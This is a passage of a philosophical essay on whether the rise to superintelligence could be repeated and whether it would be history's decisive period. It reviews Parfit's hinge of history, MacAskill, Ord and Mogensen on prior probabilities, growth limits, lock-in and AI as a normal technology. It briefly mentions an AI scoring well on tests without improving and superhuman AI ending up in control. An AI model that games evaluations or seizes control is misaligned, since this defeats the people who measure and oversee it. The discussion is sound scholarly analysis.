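Genewein and colleagues describe two ways AI could get stuck like this. One is that it may depend too heavily on human concepts. They think an AI trained only on science from before Newton would be very unlikely to discover general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. Today's AI could have a similar problem with ideas people haven't thought of yet. If so, a single AI might stay near human level until developers found a way for it to form new concepts from raw observations. Even then, it could test those concepts only as fast as real experiments could be run.

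The other problem is that developers improve AI by testing it, but they may not know how to test general abilities that no person has. If AI found ways to score well without getting better, progress could stall or reverse.

They expect major new approaches to appear mainly when the existing approach stops working, so a stall might eventually lead to another climb. Suppose the ceiling is twelve orders of magnitude above human level. The first method stops after four, and fifty years later a new one covers the other eight. The first climb would take AI past humans, but the second would be larger, and only the second would be impossible to repeat, because it would reach the ceiling.

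### Collapse and recovery

A ceiling doesn't prevent ability from falling. Karnofsky notes that his figure of about 80 fast-growing centuries assumes the economy doesn't spend many centuries shrinking. If it repeatedly collapsed and recovered, there could be any number of fast-growing centuries. Likewise, the survivors of a great war might one day reach human-level AI again.

Even a small risk of collapse adds up over long periods. If the risk is 1 percent every thousand years, civilisation has a 90 percent chance of avoiding collapse for ten thousand years but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding it for a million. For an even chance over a million years, the risk would have to fall to about 0.07 percent per thousand years. The fourth premise, that ability stays near the ceiling, is therefore much easier to defend for the next few thousand years than for the rest of time.

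Survivors might find the second rise harder, because they would have much less easily accessible coal and oil for a new industrial revolution. Murphy calls fossil fuels a "one-time energy store" and warns that finding one such source doesn't guarantee finding another.

On the other hand, survivors might still have libraries and scrap metal, and they would know that the machines had once worked. Econlib (2009) quotes Hanson's prediction that people will eventually learn everything worth knowing. If the books survived, a recovering civilisation could regain its abilities without repeating most of the discoveries, so the rise might be faster than before.

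If a collapse killed everyone, the rise could not happen again on Earth, even if intelligence had no ceiling.

### Beyond the sun

Davidson's estimate stops at the sun's whole output. The galaxy's 100 billion stars could add 11 orders of magnitude, which would raise the total from 32 to 43. A rise of nearly 17 orders in the first 25 years would then leave about 26, enough for another rise of the same size. The solar system could supply about 15 of the second rise's roughly 17 orders, and a hundred stars like the sun would supply the other two.

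The rise could be repeated, but the second rise would take far longer than the first. With the slower growth rates, it would take more than a thousand years just to use all of the sun's output, and the speed of light would then limit how quickly settlers could reach other stars.

The second rise might also increase intelligence much less than the first, because machines light years apart could hardly work as one mind. If the extra energy were only used to run more copies of the same AI, effective compute would rise by another 17 orders of magnitude, but each copy would be no more intelligent than before.

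## Would a unique rise also be a uniquely important time?

The rise to superintelligence could be unrepeatable without being unusually important. People lose their milk teeth only once, for example, and it rarely matters to the rest of their lives. The sixth line of the argument is that the rise would shape the long-run future more than any other period. Philosophers have debated a closely related claim, that the most important time in history is now.

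### The hinge of history

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In 2011 he gave the idea its best-known form: "We live during the hinge of history." He thought people would soon have much greater power to transform their surroundings and themselves. If they used it wisely for a few centuries, they would survive their most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the hinge claim without arguing for it.

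MacAskill describes two views that would support Parfit, neither of which requires a ceiling on intelligence. On the first, which he calls the Time of Perils after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, people have learned how to destroy themselves but not yet how to prevent it. If they survive the next few centuries, greater wisdom or settlements on other planets will make them much safer. On the second view, Value Lock-In, a new technology will let whoever controls it keep their values in force indefinitely. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect this technology to be superhuman AI, which might itself end up in control.

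To test Parfit's claim, MacAskill defines a time's influence as how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then rather than investing them. He chose this definition because he wants to know whether people who care about the distant future should give their money away now or later. Money that earns 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so these donors have a strong reason to wait unless the present offers unusually good opportunities.

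Influence in this sense is different from importance. If an asteroid had narrowly missed the Earth in 1600, that year would have been decisive for everything that followed, but nobody alive could have affected the outcome. MacAskill's earlier post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), also notes that the 20th century could have been more important than the 17th even if each person had more influence in the 17th, when there were about a fifth as many people. Someone could accept all of MacAskill's doubts about influence and still think that the rise of AI will decide the future.

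### MacAskill's low starting probability

MacAskill's first argument starts from the number of people who may live after us. The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Even with only a billion people per century, that makes 10¹⁶ future people, and settling a thousandth of the galaxy's stars would raise the total to about 10²⁴. MacAskill says that before we look at any evidence, we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. If that is 10²⁴ people, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, about the same as getting a royal flush three times in a row.

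Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but MacAskill doubts that anyone has enough. Even if only 100 trillion people are still to come, the starting chance is 1 in 100 million. Raising it to 1 in 10 takes evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a ratio of about 3. The case for a Time of Perils or for lock-in rests on informal arguments about events that haven't happened yet, and MacAskill sees no reason to trust them more than a good trial.

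He also finds the conclusion suspicious in itself. A fair shuffle is as likely to put a pack of cards in perfect order as in any other order, but if the cards do come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they live at the most influential time ever should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. Nearby events seem larger than distant ones, and people who want more effort to prevent extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The conquest succeeded, but the dynasty fell about 15 years later.

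In the 2019 post, MacAskill uses history to estimate how strong the evidence is. If people in one of the last hundred centuries would have had equally convincing reasons to think they lived at the hinge, such reasons multiply the odds by at most about a hundred, raising them from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. He settles on a probability between 0.1 and 1 percent, though he says the range feels made up and unstable.

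### Ord's case for expecting influential times early

Ord replied that this argument's conclusion depends mostly on its low starting probability, which he thought was the wrong one to use. Extinction or permanent lock-in would prevent later events of the same kind, so the first decisive event is more likely to come early. If every century that begins without such an event has a 10 percent chance of one, the chance that the first comes this century is 10 percent, compared with 9 percent for the next century and 8.1 percent for the one after that.

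Nobody knows the true chance per century, but a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives an estimate. If something hasn't happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is

1/(n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a first decisive event in the next century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. By his figures, about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive today, so the next century counts for about a twentieth of human history. The chance is then about 5 percent, or half that on the version of the rule he favours.

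MacAskill objects that the answer depends heavily on where the count begins. Counting centuries since the start of farming gives about 1 in 120, while counting since the first mammals gives about 1 in 2 million. He adds that nobody would use such a rule for other superlatives. For example, the first person who ever lived shouldn't have put their chance of being the funniest person in history at one half. Ord replies that he would use the rule only for events that rule out later ones. Extinction is such an event, but the birth of a funny person doesn't stop a funnier one from being born.

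Ord seems right about the kind of event that matters here. But his 5 percent is the chance that a decisive event happens, while MacAskill asks whether anyone alive at the time could make it turn out better. The chance of that could be much lower if people don't know what to do.

### Mogensen's reply

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Andreas Mogensen (2022) objects that MacAskill has changed the claim. Parfit thought the present was important partly because humanity might not survive it. In MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. This assumes humanity survives, so anyone who knew that version to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction.

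The possibility of extinction raises the starting probability that this century is the most influential one left. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that history has ten million centuries left. If this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential one left, so the probability is at least 10 percent. With N for the number of centuries left, the correct starting probability is the average of 1/N. Using 1 divided by the average of N, which is about nine million here, would wrongly give 1 in 9 million. Mogensen makes the same calculation for people. If there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people still to come is at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

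The correction is sound, but nearly all of the 10 percent comes from the case in which nobody lives later. It therefore gives little reason to think that this century would be the most influential in a civilisation that lasted a billion years. MacAskill's tiny number applies to a civilisation that does last, so he and Mogensen are partly answering different questions.

### What physical limits add

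None of these starting probabilities accounts for limits on growth. Those limits could reduce the number of centuries that might be the decisive one, as an illustrative calculation shows.

If the decisive century is equally likely to be any of the ten million centuries in a billion years, the chance that it is this one is 1 in 10 million. But Karnofsky estimates that the economy can keep growing at today's pace for at most about 82 more centuries. If the decisive century is equally likely to be any of those, the chance is about 1 in 82, more than 100,000 times higher.

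The figure of 82 is fairly secure. If the economy could become a thousand times larger than Karnofsky allows, growth of 2 percent a year would last only another 350 years, and the chance would be about 1 in 86. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the decisive century *must* be one of fast growth, and physics gives no reason to believe that. The table shows how the result changes for people who are less sure of that assumption.

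| Probability that the decisive century must be one of fast growth | Chance that it is this century |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 in 82 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 820 |
| 1 percent | 1 in 8,200 |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |

Even a small chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth makes a large difference to how likely we are to live near it. MacAskill, who reasons similarly, considers fast growth the strongest argument for thinking that the present is unusually influential. He says that someone who puts that chance at only 10 percent should think it at least 10 percent likely that the most influential time falls within the same 10,000 years as our own lives.

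But the limit on growth doesn't distinguish among the 82 centuries. Singling out the century in which AI rises requires a further claim, that growth will explode, and the limit gives no reason to expect that. If the economy began to double every year, it would reach Karnofsky's limit within about 250 years. Fast growth would then fit into three centuries, each with about a 1 in 3 chance of being the decisive one.

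### Why fast growth might matter

MacAskill suggests that rapid growth could make a period more influential. A few inventions, such as powerful AI or a very dangerous weapon, might determine how the future goes, and people are more likely to come across them when they are inventing quickly. Suppose that ten out of a thousand important inventions could decide the future. A century that produces 500 of the thousand will contain about five of the ten, while one that produces 20 will probably contain none.

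A ceiling matters to this argument because a civilisation would eventually exhaust a finite list of possible inventions, ending the risk from new ones. Without a ceiling, a decisive invention could still appear a million years from now.

However, MacAskill doesn't think fast growth makes the present *more* influential than the next few thousand years. Fast growth may also make long-term projects harder. Someone in a stable world could set up a fund to last 500 years and have some idea of what it would do, but most such plans would soon be useless if technology transformed the world every decade.

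In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Vinding proposes that small changes to a civilisation matter most when it is growing fastest. He compares civilisation to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. Patterns present while the balloon inflates stretch with it and leave a lasting mark, while earlier and later ones do not. The comparison works only if earlier patterns fade before the inflation starts. Some patterns in human history have not faded, since billions of people still follow religions that began long before the Industrial Revolution.

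Vinding calls the idea plausible but "far from clear". Small changes might matter most when growth is largest in absolute terms, which would put the critical time later. Or they might matter most when there are few people, because each person is then a larger part of the whole, which would put the critical time thousands of years ago. His proposal also requires only a peak in growth, which can occur without a ceiling.

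The speed of light gives a better physical reason to expect unusual influence early in history. Today almost anyone can communicate with almost anyone else instantly. Once people have settled other stars, messages between them will take years or millennia, so no person or group will be able to influence everybody. MacAskill accepts this as important evidence that we live at the hinge of history, but he thinks the period of fast communication could be long. People may stay on Earth for thousands of years, and light can cross even the asteroid belt in less than an hour. This argument would work just as well if intelligence had no limit.

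### Lock-in

A short period could have very long-lasting effects if it led to lock-in, where a state of affairs persists once established. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could make this possible by preserving information about what an institution's founders wanted, carrying out their intentions, and preventing disruption. The paper's examples of what has made institutions unstable in the past include foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and changes in technology or society that favour new values.

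The first part is the easiest because a computer can copy a file without error, while a king can't pass his exact intentions on to his grandson. Suppose a government stores its goals in ten places, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction in any year, and replaces lost copies every January. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten in one year is 1 in 10³⁰. For the second part, AI officials could follow the stored goals without aging or seeking power for themselves. Preventing disruption is harder, because a war or a faulty software update could ruin every copy at once.

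Lock-in doesn't require AI to be anywhere near a ceiling. Even if the ceiling were a trillion times human level, a government with AI only ten times as able as people might be able to watch every citizen and stop every revolt, provided that nobody else had anything similar. Lock-in depends on the government's advantage over its opponents. It could even prevent AI from reaching the ceiling, because rulers who feared new technology might ban further research.

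MacAskill now gives lock-in considerable weight. His paper *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that people alive today are fairly likely to be able to affect the future in extremely long-lasting ways. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarises his proposed mechanisms, which include AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He is not very confident that these will occur. But in *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than 1 in 3. If it leads to explosive technological and industrial growth, he expects many of the mechanisms to arrive in quick succession.

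This is consistent with his scepticism about the hinge of history, because an event can have lasting effects without being the most influential one ever. A later event might matter more. So a person can doubt that the present is the hinge and still think that a great deal depends on it.

Expansion into space could make a temporary technological lead permanent. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how a country or company that was briefly ahead could take unclaimed resources in the solar system, including far more of the sun's energy than reaches the Earth. It could then outgrow its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely.

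A ceiling could weaken this kind of lock-in or strengthen it. A leader can stay ahead forever if technology can keep improving forever, but a ceiling would let others eventually match its technology, leaving the leader with only its larger share of resources. That share might be very secure, though, if even the best possible weapons couldn't overcome the best possible defences.

Lock-in is also one of the less developed parts of the case for a decisive century. Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century ever, admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* that his main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated the Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Lock-in then wouldn't last forever, but a regime that lasted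 a billion years would still make the century of its founding extremely important.

### Technological maturity

Lock-in could survive if invention ended. Bostrom uses the term *technological maturity* for the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable. Karnofsky thinks an explosion in economic and scientific progress could lead there. Technological maturity requires a ceiling on productivity and control, because without one no civilisation could be close to the maximum.

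Maturity would make lock-in easier to maintain. New technology often weakens established powers, as the printing press weakened the Catholic Church's control over what Europeans read. A mature civilisation would have no important inventions left to make, so its rulers would not face this threat. They could still quarrel with one another, and their subjects could still change their minds about what is right. A government could also remove the threat from new technology much earlier by banning research.

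The timing may not fit the usual picture of superintelligence either. If energy use grew only about as fast as it has in the past, maturity would come many centuries after AI passed human level, and any lock-in that depended on maturity could not happen before then.

### Later generations may know more

MacAskill's second argument is that people's influence has grown along with their knowledge, and will probably keep growing. He considers a well-educated European in 1600 who wanted to use their money to help future generations. That person would probably have believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was natural, and would have known of no threat to human survival that anyone could reduce. Passing the money on to us would have been much wiser than spending it. Knowledge has kept improving since. Scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. MacAskill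 hopes our descendants will find our mistakes just as astonishing.

Mogensen finds it surprising that influence would grow over time, since earlier people shape the lives of later ones and never the reverse. He thinks MacAskill gets this result only by not counting investment as influence, and that the line between investing and spending is unclear. For example, MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, yet suggests that shaping religious values in 1600 might have been a good way to spend resources directly.

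Mogensen also argues that a donor can't use the trend to decide whether to wait. Suppose that spending and investing have always done equal amounts of good, and that both have become more effective over the centuries. A donor who saw only that spending had become more effective might decide to save for the future, although the two options are still equally good. This is a strong objection to the practical advice, but not to the simpler point that better-informed people make better decisions.

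A ceiling on knowledge would eventually end the trend. MacAskill expects the growth of understanding to slow, and he notes that every generation that waits has less future left to affect. The most influential time could therefore come near the ceiling, when people know nearly everything useful but still have important choices to make. That could be long after AI passes human level.

But the choices might not stay open until then. If a government used moderately capable AI to permanently lock in its values in 2040, wiser people in 2140 could do nothing about it. A period's influence depends on whether knowledge or lock-in comes first, and AI could speed up both.

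### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that AI will bring a decisive period. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them and reorganised their work. Genewein and colleagues include this as one possible future, in which AI has profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and societies adapt without large disruptions.

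A normal technology can have a physical limit. Lighting is already close to its limit, and no single decade of its improvement determined the long-run future. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI changes the world only as fast as people adopt it, however capable the best laboratory system is. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI with diagnoses has ten years to notice what goes wrong. Slow adoption also gives governments time to correct their mistakes, which makes accidental lock-in less likely.

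AI's small effect on employment by mid-2026 fits this view, although a few years of data can't rule out a faster change later. The view is less convincing about deliberate attempts to gain power. Hospitals, schools and small firms adopt new technology slowly because many people have to agree and change how they work. A government or company that owned its data centres could put millions of AI systems to work without waiting for anyone else.
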